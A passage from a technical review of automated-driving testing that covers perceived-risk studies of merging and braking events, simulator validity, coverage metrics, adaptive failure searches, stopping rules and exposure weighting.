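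He and colleagues then fitted an equation to the remaining ratings. With braking intensity L as a positive number, it is

$$R = 9.38 - 2.47\ln g + 0.20L - 0.038y + 0.47f$$

where g is the smallest gap in metres, y is the number of years the person has held a licence, and f is 1 for women and 0 for men. For a man with 20 years' experience, a smallest gap of 10 m and braking at 5 m/s², the predicted rating is 3.9.

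The formula uses the logarithm of the gap, so halving any gap adds 1.7 points. Raising the braking intensity from 2 to 8 m/s² adds 1.2 points if the smallest gap stays the same. Close to contact, the formula can give impossible ratings. For the same man, a gap of 0.5 m and braking at 8 m/s² would give about 12 on a scale that stops at 10.

Because of the logarithm, equal steps in distance produce unequal steps in perceived risk. If the smallest gaps equalled the merging distances, going from 25 m to 15 m would add 1.3 points to the risk rating, and going from 15 m to 5 m would add 2.7. A middle level of about 11 m would split the range evenly in perceived risk. This is another reason to space distances by a constant factor, at least when the purpose is to measure how people respond.

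The equation predicts average ratings much better than individual ones. It accounts for 94 per cent of the variance in the average ratings of the 20 events, with a typical error of 0.4 points, but only 49 per cent in individual ratings, with a typical error of 1.8 points. The effects of experience and sex are also less certain than one would expect from 428 ratings, because they all came from 22 people and the original group included only six women.

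Drivers rated their trust 0.37 points higher after the second showing of an event than after the first, other things being equal. Average trust on a questionnaire given before and after the drive also rose, from 6.8 to 7.9. Repetition was not kept as a predictor in the equation for risk. A tester can therefore probably show a cell twice to get a steadier risk rating, but trust ratings from late in a session aren't comparable with early ones.

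He and colleagues found no difference between hard braking with and without a merge. Their comparison included only one braking-only event, at the mildest of the three distances, so it is weak evidence that the merge itself adds nothing at 5 m.

### 105 events on video

Nine cells and 25 people are too few to reveal much about speed or sideways motion. The successor study, *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, moved the task online and used four grids.

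| Type of event | Distances | Other parameters | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car merges, then brakes | 5, 15, 25 m | Speed 80, 100, 120 km/h; braking 2, 5, 8 m/s² | 27 |
| Lead car brakes | 5, 15, 25 m | Same speeds and braking | 27 |
| Car changes lanes towards the test vehicle | 5, 15 m | Sideways motion at 1 m/s, at 3 m/s, in stages or abandoned; cautious, mild or aggressive automation | 24 |
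| Test vehicle merges into traffic | 5, 15, 25 m | Same speeds and braking | 27 |

The researchers cut each event into six-second clips, with five clips for most events and six for the lane changes. Participants watched the clips in order and, after each one, rated its most dangerous moment from 0 to 10. Each participant saw 16 events, four of each type. Of the 2,341 people who started, 2,164 finished in a plausible time.

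The researchers then dropped a person's ratings for an event if their correlation with the average ratings for that event was below 0.3. This left 141,628 ratings. The sixteen events make 84 clips per person, so the screening removed about 22 per cent of all ratings.

The check is a sensible way to catch people who weren't paying attention, but someone who saw little danger in a mild event and gave nearly the same low rating to every clip could also easily fail it. The ratings for mild events may therefore exclude some participants who found them harmless.

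A manipulation check then tested whether the parameters that the designers varied changed the ratings. The table gives each parameter's effect as partial eta squared, the share of the variance that the parameter explains once the other parameters' contributions are set aside. The figures in a row can therefore add up to more than 1.

| Type of event | Clip number | Distance | Speed | Braking intensity |
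|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car merges, then brakes | 0.571 | 0.169 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Lead car brakes | 0.439 | 0.321 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| Test vehicle merges | 0.448 | 0.136 | 0.018 | 0.005 |

For the lane changes, distance scored 0.052, the type of sideways motion 0.005 and the style of the automation 0.007.

All of these effects are statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that their grids produced reliable differences in perceived risk. But with more than 30,000 ratings for each type of event, almost any difference is significant, so the effect sizes are more informative. Distance explained more than fifty times as much variance as braking intensity when the lead car braked, and more still when another car merged. Clip number had the largest effect throughout, because danger builds up and fades within an event. The screening will have exaggerated that effect, since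 it kept the people whose ratings followed the average pattern.

### Why braking intensity counted for so little

Much of the gap between distance and braking in these figures comes from how the study measured them. It would therefore be a mistake to drop the braking axis because of that gap, even though doing so would remove two-thirds of the cells.

The analysis averages each parameter's effect over all the clips in an event. When a test vehicle follows another car, the distance is visible in every clip, while the braking occurs in one or two of the five. In the other clips, braking intensity can have little or no influence on the rating. One clip that showed only close following reached an estimated peak of 5.4, slightly above the 5.1 for a clip in which the lead car braked. The same reasoning explains why distance had a larger effect in the lead-braking events (0.321) than in the merges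 (0.169), where no gap is visible until the other car arrives.

Braking matters more in studies with one rating per event. *Designing user interfaces for partially automated Vehicles* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 drivers in the same simulator, using the four corners of the example grid plus events in which the automation changed lanes. The effect size on perceived risk was 0.90 for the merging gap and 0.79 for the automation's action (braking at 2 m/s², braking at 8 m/s² or changing lanes). Unlike the online analysis, this one removes differences between people, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but the ratio between the two parameters here is far below fifty to one.

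Kim and colleagues also found a strong interaction between distance and braking, with a much larger difference between gentle and hard braking at 5 m than at 25 m. Drivers stepped on the brake themselves only in the combination of 5 m and 8 m/s². This interaction is not visible in an average over all distances, or in an equation like the one above, which adds the same 1.2 points for hard braking at every gap.

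The relative importance of distance and braking also depends on the ranges tested. A parameter explains more variance if the designer varies it more widely, and the longest distance in these grids is five times the shortest. By the 2022 equation, going through the whole braking range, from 2 to 8 m/s², changes the predicted rating about as much as shortening the distance from 25 m to 15 m. In a grid with distances of 20 to 25 m, distance would change the rating by only 0.6 points, and braking would look more important.

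The final speed was also fixed, which made the harder braking events shorter. The online study reused this scenario for its merges. If the car had braked to a standstill, viewers would have had longer to see a more dangerous situation develop.

Finally, viewers can see distance much more easily than deceleration. From a driver's seat about 2 m behind the front bumper, a car 1.8 m wide fills roughly 15 degrees of the view at a gap of 5 m and 4 degrees at 25 m. If it starts braking at 8 m/s² from 25 m, it still fills about 4 degrees half a second later. Ordinary brake lights look the same for gentle and hard braking. A driver in a real car would soon feel the test vehicle's own deceleration, but someone watching a video can't.

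These explanations overlap, and the published figures aren't enough to separate them. A simple first step would be to repeat the analysis using only the clip in which the braking happens and include an interaction between distance and braking. A new study should also report effects in points on the rating scale. "Hard braking adds 1.2 points" is easier to use than a share of variance, and it depends less on how widely the other parameters vary.

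### A model of how hard a collision is to avoid

An equation fitted to merges is hard to apply to a car that drifts over from the next lane. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) proposes a more general measure, potential collision avoidance difficulty (PCAD). Its premise is that a situation feels risky when escaping it would take a large change of speed or direction.

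The calculation uses the other car's position and velocity to find all the velocities at which the test vehicle would avoid a collision. Velocity includes both speed and direction, so the vehicle can swerve as well as brake. Difficulty is defined as the smallest change from the vehicle's current velocity to one that avoids a collision.

In the cell with a 15 m starting gap and 8 m/s² braking, one second after the merging car starts to brake, the gap is 11 m and is closing at 8 m/s if the test vehicle is still at 100 km/h. By braking alone, the test vehicle would have to lose 8 m/s. To pass beside the merging car, it needs to move sideways by that car's width, 1.8 m, while it closes the 11 m, which takes a sideways speed of about 1.3 m/s. The difficulty is therefore 1.3 m/s. In the 5 m row, it is 0.8 m/s with gentle braking and 7 m/s with the hardest braking.

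Like time to collision, this measure misses risk when the two speeds are equal, because the difficulty is then zero. He, Happee and Wang therefore add an imaginary velocity to each car to represent the occupant's worry that the other driver might suddenly brake or that the automation might control the car imprecisely. They also give the result more weight at higher speeds, because a crash would be worse.

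PCAD explained 58 per cent of the variance in the average ratings of the 2022 merges without the imaginary velocities, and 90 per cent with them. The simple regression also explained 90 per cent, so a tester with a one-lane grid gains little from the more complicated model. PCAD did better than the regression on a second dataset, in which stationary obstacles suddenly appeared ahead of the car or off to one side. It again explained 90 per cent of the variance, while the regression explained only 38 per cent.

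PCAD has a term for the other car's deceleration, but its fitted coefficient is just 0.01 s, so braking at 8 m/s² contributes 0.08 m/s. The model's output therefore depends on the speed difference that braking has already produced and hardly at all on the braking itself. The model also counts a swerve as an escape whether or not the next lane is free, although the drivers in the 2022 simulator couldn't steer.

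In the online study, the researchers fitted PCAD to some of the 105 events and tested it on the rest. Its typical error was 1.6 points, compared with 0.5 for a neural network that took 36 measurements of the cars' motion as input. The network predicted a curve of risk over time that the researchers had inferred from the clip ratings, so how much the 0.5 means depends on how accurate that curve is.

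There is also some doubt about the curve's timing. The online study's researchers used typical shapes from the 2022 drivers' pressure-sensor recordings to estimate how perceived risk rises and falls within a clip. But He, Happee and Wang had already reported that those drivers pressed the sensor in a fixed pattern regardless of the risk at that moment, and had declined to use the recordings as evidence about timing. The researchers tested their method on nine simulator events they had held back, and the curves matched well, with an average error of 0.29 points. If everyone pressed in much the same rhythm, though, a shape taken from some events would fit the others whatever people felt. The peaks are more reliable, since the average peak pressure for each event agreed closely with the spoken ratings. A designer can compare levels using the peaks and the clip ratings, without the curves.

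### What participants couldn't feel or do

The 2022 simulator can tilt and shake, but He and colleagues left the motion platform switched off. The online study still calls that experiment "high-fidelity", which fits the wide screen and real cockpit but not the feel of the car. The missing motion is a serious gap in an experiment about braking, because decelerating at 6 m/s² pushes a driver into the seat belt with a force of more than half their weight.

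Other laboratories do reproduce this. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* describes a 2025 experiment in which a driver drove an instrumented car towards a real pedestrian on an airfield. The researchers then used the measured accelerations and rotations to control a simulator's motion platform, so participants felt a version of the original drive. A platform can convey the onset of strong braking but can't sustain it for long, because it soon runs out of travel.

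The online participants watched a screen, couldn't intervene, and stopped every six seconds to give a rating, which broke up an event that would last half a minute on the road. The researchers acknowledge most of these limitations and advise using the ratings to compare events, not to estimate how much risk people would perceive in a real automated vehicle.

Letting drivers intervene changes the event as well as their experience of it. Seven of the 25 drivers in the 2022 study braked at least once, which altered the gap they then rated. These drivers also reported more risk and less trust than the others. A video shows everyone the same event, which is an advantage for checking levels. However, viewers cannot intervene, which is the option that matters most to a worried driver.

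None of the studies staged a failure, so by the tenth merge a participant has good reason to expect the car to cope and to rate the danger lower. Staging a failure would remove that reassurance but would also affect every later rating, so it should come at the end of a session or in a separate group.

### The same sensor on a real motorway

Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) used the pressure sensor on public roads in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*. Thirty people drove a Toyota Corolla with adaptive cruise control and steering support on an 83 km route near Delft and Rotterdam, partly with the automation on and partly with it off. As in the simulator, they pressed the sensor whenever they felt at risk.

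Drivers reported risk in only 3.2 per cent of the moments when the headway fell below 0.8 s, 5.3 per cent of those when time to collision fell below 3 s, and 6.5 per cent of those with braking harder than 2.5 m/s². Six cells of the example grid are clearly within the headway range below 0.8 s, where drivers rarely reported risk on the road, and the other three are on its edge.

The low number of presses is partly a measurement problem. Half of the drivers said they sometimes forgot to press the sensor, half said they sometimes pressed late, and only eight had no difficulty with it. Stapel and colleagues suspect that driving on a public road left too little attention for the task. But even if drivers had missed half the moments that worried them, the share for short headways would still be only about 6 per cent.

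A better explanation is that the events were different. On the quieter motorway, short headways occurred about 81 times an hour in manual driving and 11 times an hour with the automation on. Many of them must have been the driver's own choice, and many of the strong-braking events were drivers slowing down for a roundabout. A gap the driver chooses feels different from one created by another car merging 5 m ahead. The road study recorded few merges of any kind, so it can't show how people would rate the example grid on a real motorway.

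It does show that headway alone is a poor guide to what people notice. Stapel and colleagues go further and write that short times to collision were often perceived as risky while short headways were not, but "often" is too strong when the figures are 5.3 and 3.2 per cent.

Bodily signals can't yet replace asking people how dangerous a level feels. In the simulator, average pupil size followed average perceived risk in the most critical events. On the road, pupil size and heart rate showed no response at the moments when drivers reported risk. Skin conductance did respond on average, but it stood out from the background in fewer than half of the events, and a neural network using all three signals couldn't reliably separate risky moments from uneventful ones.

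### Which simulator results carry over to the road

Researchers who compare simulators with real driving distinguish absolute validity from relative validity. A simulator has absolute validity if it produces the same values as real driving, such as the same average speed. It has relative validity if it produces the same pattern of differences, so that a bend that slows drivers on the road also slows them in the simulator.

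Wynne, Beanland and Salmon (2019), in *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, found 44 studies that made a direct comparison. The simulator met one standard or the other in about half of them and neither in a third. The relationship between a simulator's realism and its validity wasn't straightforward, so more realistic equipment didn't guarantee valid results. The 2022 study's ratings therefore aren't invalid just because the motion platform was off, and turning it on wouldn't have validated them.

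*Simulator Validity*, a review chapter, is more positive. It concludes that behaviour in simulators approximates behaviour on the road without exactly replicating it, and it lists speed, lane position and the onset of braking among the measures found to be valid. These all describe what drivers do, and there is much less evidence about how safe they feel. Ratings also have no natural unit, so a 6 in the laboratory may not equal a 6 on a motorway.

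Two simulators can agree with each other without matching real driving. *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* reports on 30 experienced drivers who drove two simulators and took a road test with an expert assessor. The simulators agreed well with each other, but performance in them was only weakly related to performance on the road. The same caution applies to the Delft studies, which share a research group, simulation software and event designs. Agreement between the online and simulator ratings shows that the results don't depend on the screen or the participants, but it doesn't test the ratings against real driving.

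On this evidence, the order of the distances is the result most likely to hold on real roads. The simulator and online studies all found it, with large effects, and a car at 5 m looks as close on a screen as it does through a windscreen if the display has the right scale. The size of the braking effect is much less certain, because the lack of physical motion affects it most. Absolute thresholds, such as a rule that events rated above 6 are unacceptable, shouldn't be used outside the laboratory where they were measured. *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour* (He, 2024) recommends adding on-road tests and more diverse participants. A practical start would be to run a few of the milder cells on a test track, with a professional driver in the merging car.

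### How many people a pilot needs

Before building a full study around a grid, a designer can check whether neighbouring cells feel different. Suppose each participant rates two cells once. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of δ points, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the study needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

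participants, where σ is the typical error of a single rating. The 2022 study gives σ = 1.8. For the step from 5 to 15 m, worth 2.7 points, seven people are enough. The step from 15 to 25 m, worth 1.3 points, needs about 30. One step in braking intensity, from 2 to 5 m/s² or from 5 to 8 m/s², is worth only 0.6 points and needs about 140.

These numbers are probably too high, because the 1.8 includes steady differences between cautious and relaxed people, which cancel out when the same person rates both cells. Showing each cell twice could roughly halve the numbers. Braking has a larger effect at short distances, so a pilot of the braking levels should start with the 5 m row, where fewer people are needed to find a difference. If a few dozen people can't tell braking at 2 m/s² from braking at 5 m/s² when a car merges 25 m ahead, the designer can drop one of those cells and use the time to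 test a distance of 10 m.

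## Measuring coverage and adding tests where the outcome changes

Running all nine cells of the example grid gives complete coverage but doesn't show exactly how close a hard-braking car can merge before the test vehicle hits it. When the merging car brakes at 8 m/s² to 60 km/h, the idealised test vehicle collides at a gap of 5 m and avoids the collision at 15 m, so the outcome could change anywhere between those two gaps.

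Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions that the tests have reached, so a coverage figure means little unless the tester names the set. In published work, the set may consist of parameter values, degrees of danger or situations recorded in traffic. The example grid's coverage differs greatly across these three sets.

### Parameter bins

The simplest measure divides each parameter's range into intervals, called bins, and counts the bins that contain a test:

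$$C_{\text{parameter}} = \frac{\text{bins with at least one test}}{\text{all bins of that parameter}}$$

Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the built-in autopilot of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They averaged the share of bins containing a test over five parameters: the car's speed (7 bins), the pedestrian's or cyclist's speed (5), the angle of approach (8), the distance (9) and the time of appearance (6). After 1,024 runs, every bin contained a test, and they reported coverage of 100 per cent.

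That target is very easy to reach because each run fills one bin for each of the five parameters, so nine well-chosen runs would have been enough. The bins form 15,120 combinations, and 1,024 runs can reach at most 7 per cent of them. Chandra Shekar and Arab also reported testing 87 per cent of the critical combinations, which is possible only if fewer than 1,200 of the 15,120 count as critical.

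In the example grid, three runs fill every bin: 5 m with 2 m/s², 15 m with 5 m/s² and 25 m with 8 m/s². They leave out the harshest cell. Counting combinations is stricter:

$$C_{\text{cells}} = \frac{\text{cells with at least one test}}{\text{all cells}}$$

By this measure the three runs score 33 per cent and the full grid 100 per cent. But the score depends on the bin widths, so a coverage figure means little without them. Steps of 1 m and 1 m/s² would divide the same ranges into 120 cells, and the full grid's nine runs would fill 7.5 per cent of them.

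### Degrees of danger

A tester can also divide the outcomes into bands and count the bands that the tests reached:

$$C_{\text{criticality}} = \frac{\text{bands with at least one run}}{\text{all bands}}$$

Zhou sorts runs into five bands by their smallest time to collision: a collision, up to 0.5 s, 0.5 to 1 s, 1 to 2 s, and more than 2 s. For the idealised test vehicle, which reacts in 0.75 s and brakes at 6 m/s², the example grid gives these values.

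| Merging distance | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 3.0 s | collision | collision |
| 15 m | 9.6 s | 3.6 s | 1.2 s |
| 25 m | 16.3 s | 6.3 s | 2.5 s |

The nine runs reach three of the five bands, or 60 per cent. The two empty bands both cover near misses. At 8 m/s², the smallest time to collision falls below 0.5 s without contact only when the merging distance is between 10.9 and about 11.7 m, so a grid with 10 m steps will usually miss this range.

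A low coverage score can mean that the tests were too easy or that the vehicle drove well, since a vehicle that never collides can't fill the collision band. A full score requires only one run in each band, so it doesn't show where the outcome changes.

### Situations recorded in traffic

The third set comes from recordings:

$$C_{\text{traffic}} = \frac{\text{recorded events that resemble at least one test}}{\text{all recorded events}}$$

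The tester has to define "resemble", for example as having a gap within 5 m of a tested one. About a tenth of the cut-ins that Stepien and colleagues analysed were severe, and the example grid's distances suit those. If the grid matched every severe cut-in and no normal ones, it would score about 10 per cent. The true score might be higher, because some normal cut-ins also have short gaps, or lower if the braking has to match too. Either way, it is far below the grid's 100 per cent coverage of cells.

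This measure can also show that a whole type of event is missing or nearly so. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) described each traffic scene as a network of road users linked by relations such as "leading" or "in the next lane". They then searched for 18 patterns in the networks from 17,000 scenes recorded in six US cities and 2,050 scenes of scripted traffic in CARLA. Cut-outs at intersections appeared in 8.2 per cent of the recorded scenes but only 0.3 per cent of the simulated ones. That is about six simulated scenes, so the pattern would count as covered if the test were only whether it appeared at all.

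The 18 patterns accounted for only 62 per cent of the road users, so a test set could contain every pattern and still leave out much of the traffic.

Mühlenstädt and Bause also looked for missing speeds within a pattern. They flagged a speed bin if it held at least 0.5 per cent of the recorded values and the simulated share was less than 15 per cent of the recorded share. This rule needs a lot of simulated data. If a pattern has only 200 simulated vehicles, a bin that holds 0.5 per cent of the recorded values will be empty by chance alone more than a third of the time, even when the two speed distributions are identical.

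Sorting recordings by hand is slow, so *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) trained models to do it, using a list of 95 conflict types from a US study of instrumented cars. People labelled some ten-second clips, and a vision-language model learned from them and labelled more. A smaller model then learned to predict those labels from data the car's software had already computed. Errors in the larger model's labels can carry over to the smaller one, so a tester should check a sample by hand, especially of the rare types.

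### Halving the interval

None of these figures says where the test vehicle starts to fail. To find that distance, the tester can take two neighbouring cells with different outcomes and run the midpoint, then repeat this in whichever half still contains the change. For the idealised test vehicle at 8 m/s², four runs give:

| Merging distance | Result | The change lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | collision at 12 km/h | 10 and 15 m |
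| 12.5 m | avoided by 1.6 m | 10 and 12.5 m |
| 11.25 m | avoided by 0.3 m | 10 and 11.25 m |
| 10.625 m | collision at 7 km/h | 10.625 and 11.25 m |

The calculated boundary of 10.9 m is inside the final interval. An interval of width W shrinks to

$$\frac{W}{2^n}$$

after n runs, so four runs reduce 10 m to about 0.6 m. Evenly spaced runs would need 15 to do the same. The runs at 12.5 and 11.25 m also fill the two empty danger bands, which raises that score from 60 to 100 per cent.

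At 5 m/s² the outcome also changes between 5 and 15 m, and four more runs narrow the boundary to between 6.25 and 6.9 m. At 2 m/s² the test passes at all three distances, so no more runs are needed. The method takes 17 runs in total, compared with 99 for a grid with the same 0.6 m spacing throughout.

The method assumes that the outcome changes only once along the line, which may not hold for software that switches strategies. Suppose the test vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² when a car merges less than 13 m ahead, but at a more comfortable 4.5 m/s² when the car merges at 13 m or more. With the gentler braking, the test vehicle needs a gap of 14.3 m to avoid a collision, so it collides from 5 to 10.9 m and again from 13 to 14.3 m. The four runs in the table give the same results as before, so the tester never finds the second group of collisions.

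This vehicle avoids the merging car by 1.6 m when the merge starts from 12.5 m, but by only 0.7 m when it starts from 15 m. The verdicts alone don't show this difference. The margin shrinks even though the event gets easier, which is a good reason to test the distances in between.

Sometimes the outcome changes twice as a parameter increases, for purely geometric reasons. In the earlier cut-in with a 15 m gap, the cars touch side to side only at sideways speeds between 0.7 and 1.2 m/s. If the test vehicle brakes in time when the other car cuts in faster than that, runs at 0.5 and 1.5 m/s both pass, so the tester sees no change of outcome to locate between them.

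A few evenly spaced runs, including some between cells with the same outcome, should come before the tests added where the outcome changes. These runs can still miss a narrow strip where the outcome differs. Runs every 5 m have about a one-in-four chance of hitting a randomly placed strip 1.3 m wide.

If random variation between runs produces one wrong verdict, the search continues in the wrong half of the interval, and later runs never correct it. The tester should repeat the runs at both ends of the final interval, and stop narrowing once the interval is as small as the error in setting the distance.

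### Searching several parameters at once

The boundary where the outcome changes is a line with two parameters and a surface with three. Finding the critical distance for every combination of three other parameters, each with ten levels, would take 1,000 searches, or 4,000 runs if each search takes four.

A surrogate model, which is a fast statistical approximation of the simulator fitted to the runs so far, reduces this number. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted outcome μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every untested combination x. It assumes that similar combinations have similar outcomes, so the uncertainty is small near completed runs and grows with distance from them.

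Verdicts alone are a poor basis for such a model because the measured values contain most of the information. For the idealised vehicle at 8 m/s², a merging distance of 15 m leaves a gap of 4.1 m, and 12.5 m leaves 1.6 m. Each metre of merging distance adds a metre of remaining gap, so two passing runs are enough to predict contact at 10.9 m. The measure should also reflect the severity of a collision, since the smallest gap is zero for both a light touch and a violent crash. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) solved this by scoring a collision as half the impact speed and a miss as minus the smallest distance.

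The search then has to choose between exploiting what it knows, by testing near earlier failures, and exploring where it knows little. If the outcome is the smallest gap, one rule is to run the combination with the lowest value of

$$\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where κ sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose the model predicts a gap of 1 m for event A, with an uncertainty of 0.3 m, and 4 m for event B in an untested corner, with an uncertainty of 2.5 m. With κ = 1 the scores are 0.7 and 1.5, so the search runs A. With κ = 2 they are 0.4 and −1, so it runs B.

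This rule is for finding the worst event. To map the boundary between passing and failing instead, the tester can choose the combination with the smallest |μ(x) − h|/σ(x), where h is the pass/fail limit. The model's pass/fail prediction is least certain there. Yildiz and colleagues mention a method called GUARD that similarly uses Gaussian processes to divide the parameter space without bins.

Schütt's *Exploration and Cluster-Based Analysis of Simulated Logical Scenarios* used a Gaussian process to choose the roughly 400 runs described earlier for the right-turn scenario with a pedestrian. Each of five criticality measures had its own search of up to 105 runs, and together the searches needed 373 different runs. A grid with 50 pedestrian delays, 250 starting positions and 50 speeds for another car would have had 625,000 cells and taken 217 days.

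That comparison overstates the search's advantage, because nobody needs so fine a grid and the other car's speed hardly affected the result. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) reports a smaller advantage for a motion planner, where the search found the clusters of failures with ten to a hundred times fewer simulations than a full grid.

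### Rewarding variety as well as danger

A search optimized only for danger tends to return the same failure many times. Javanmardi and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated intersection where two cars took the same exit. They varied both cars' entry times and the speed of one car. Their genetic algorithm improved a population of 500 events over 60 generations by combining and altering the most dangerous ones. To preserve variety, it grouped similar events and kept the most dangerous one in each group.

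When the algorithm grouped events by their parameters, a typical run returned six dangerous events but only two kinds of conflict. Grouping by the angles between the cars at the most dangerous moment gave four distinct events, including rear-end collisions that grouping by parameters had missed. At a roundabout, grouping by parameters returned nine events of two kinds, while grouping by angles returned three events, each of a different kind.

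The car under threat drove at a fixed 5 m/s and never reacted, so the experiment tests the search method and not a driving system. The angles also wouldn't help with the example grid, where every collision is rear-end. A tester could instead group those failures by impact speed, or by whether the test vehicle braked late, weakly or not at all.

Javanmardi and colleagues measure the variety of M events as the average difference between pairs:

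$$Q = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} d_{ij}$$

where d is the difference between events i and j, based on the angles. Q can fall when a set improves. Two events that differ by 1 have a Q of 1, and adding a third event halfway between them lowers it to 0.67. The number of distinct kinds is easier to interpret, provided the tester defines "distinct" beforehand.

*DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) searches for test scenarios for driving software that are both dangerous and varied. It divides the parameter space into cells. While the share of recent runs that are critical stays above a threshold, it makes small changes to earlier events. When the share drops below the threshold, it moves to untested cells, many of them next to cells that have already produced failures.

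They tested two learned driving agents in CARLA, with 600 runs each, and compared their method with MDPFuzz, an existing tool. For the agent trained by reinforcement learning, their method found critical events in 42 cells and MDPFuzz found them in 9. For the agent trained to imitate drivers, the figures were 67 and 14. The total number of critical events rose by 183 per cent for the first agent but only 25 per cent for the second, so the gain for the second agent was mostly in the variety of critical events.

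CARLA's maps restrict where vehicles can start, so Chu and colleagues left random testing out of the driving comparison. Including it would have been useful, because random testing did surprisingly well in an aircraft collision-avoidance task. In 100,000 runs it found about 360 critical events in 303 cells, while the new guided search found 973 in 135 cells. Guided search is better for collecting many examples of known problems, but random testing may reveal more separate problems.

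### A search on lead-vehicle braking

Zhou's experiment is closer to the example grid. It tested version 7.0 of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, as it followed a lead vehicle that slowed down. At each step, the search changed one of four parameters to reach a nearby untested combination and kept that combination if it was more dangerous. It occasionally kept a less dangerous one to avoid getting stuck around a single failure. Each method had a stated budget of 11,000 runs for a grid of 60,480 cells.

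| Search method | Runs that ended in a collision | Collision cells found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou's search | 23.0% | 96.8% |
| Same search without the nearby-cell step | 13.6% | 78.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 13.5% | 77.3% |
| Random | 4.4% | 25.1% |

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages in the last column. Zhou defines each percentage as a share of all the collisions that the four methods found, which would leave out any collision that all four missed. But the published figures can't all follow that definition, because the four shares for harmless events add up to only 56 per cent when they should add up to at least 100.

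The lead vehicle's deceleration also varied randomly within each run, so a cell near the boundary could produce a collision in one run and none in the next. "Found" therefore means that one run in that cell ended in a collision.

### What a search can miss or exaggerate

A search finds whatever scores high on its measure, including faults in the simulation. In some of Schütt's runs, the simulated pedestrian couldn't react and walked into the stationary test vehicle, which most of the measures rated as highly critical. Measures based on the pedestrian also missed dangerous encounters with a truck, which showed up when Schütt scored the traffic as a whole. Someone should watch a replay of each kind of failure before it is reported.

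In the example grid, a search for the most dangerous event leads to 5 m and 8 m/s², where a careful human might also crash. It is more useful to search for events that the reference driver avoids and the test vehicle doesn't. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that a vehicle can satisfy many safety requirements simply by not moving. The tester should record progress along the road as well as collisions, to detect vehicles that are too cautious.

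The results also apply to only one version of the software. If an update cuts the test vehicle's reaction time from 0.75 to 0.5 s, the boundary at 8 m/s² moves from 10.9 to 8.1 m. Rerunning the two ends of the old interval, 10.625 and 11.25 m, is a quick way to check for such a shift. If one still passes and the other fails, the boundary is probably still between them. If both pass, it has moved to a shorter distance, and if both fail, to a longer one. This check won't find new failures elsewhere, so a major update needs a new search.

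Adaptive searches, like random draws, expose vehicles to different events, which makes the vehicles hard to compare. To avoid this, testers can run every vehicle on the same fixed grid, then add adaptive runs and report them separately.

### When to stop

| Stopping rule | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The run budget is spent | The test vehicle fails in the events found |
| Every cell contains a test | No cell of the stated size is completely untested |
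| The interval around a change is short enough | The position of the boundary on that line, if the outcome changes only once |
| The surrogate model stops improving | More runs of this kind would add little, if the outcome varies smoothly |
| Recent runs reveal no new kind of failure | This search has probably found most of what it can find |
| A set number of random runs all pass | An upper limit on the share of the range that fails |

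Schütt combined two of these rules, stopping after 105 runs or when the model's precision no longer improved. Four of the five searches used all 105 runs. A model can also stop improving because it has converged on wrong predictions. In the example with two groups of collisions, a smooth model fitted mainly to runs below 12.5 m would have no basis for predicting a collision at 13 m.

Only the last rule quantifies what the tests may have missed. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* warns that search methods are approximate and can't guarantee finding the most critical events, so a search that finds no failure proves little by itself. The tester also can't treat the search's runs as a random sample, because earlier results determined which scenarios were run next.

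The tester can afterwards add a random sample from the part of the range where the vehicle is expected to pass. As in the replay check, if all 59 sampled runs pass, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the vehicle fails in less than 5 per cent of that part. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent at the same confidence requires 299 runs, all of them passes.

Even so, random runs can miss small regions. The second group of collisions, from 13 to 14.3 m at 8 m/s², narrows as the braking gets gentler and disappears below about 6.8 m/s². It covers only about 0.8 per cent of the part of the grid where the tester would expect a pass. Fifty-nine random runs have roughly a one-in-three chance of hitting it, and about 390 runs are needed for a 95 per cent chance.

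## Weighting results by how often events occur in traffic

Random runs can show that a test vehicle fails in less than 5 per cent of a range. To turn such a result into a crash rate, the tester also needs to know how often each event occurs in real traffic, which is called its exposure.

### From failed cells to a failure rate

In the example grid, the idealised test vehicle collides in two cells when the merging car slows to 60 km/h. Both have a merging distance of 5 m, one with braking at 5 m/s² and the other at 8 m/s². Two cells out of nine is 22 per cent. Now suppose that 10 of every million merges fall in the first of these cells and 1 in the second. (These exposures are invented, like the others in this section's worked examples.) If p is a cell's share of all merges and f is the probability that the test vehicle fails there, the failure rate is

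$$\gamma = \sum_{\text{cells}} p\,f$$

Here f is 1 in two cells and 0 in the rest, so the vehicle fails in 11 of every million merges. The share of failed cells is about 20,000 times higher than this failure rate.

Counting failures on the grid can also rank vehicles in the wrong order. A second vehicle that fails only in the mildest cell, 25 m with 2 m/s², has one failure, while the first has two. If 2,000 of every million merges fall in that cell, the second vehicle fails about 180 times as often on the road as the first.

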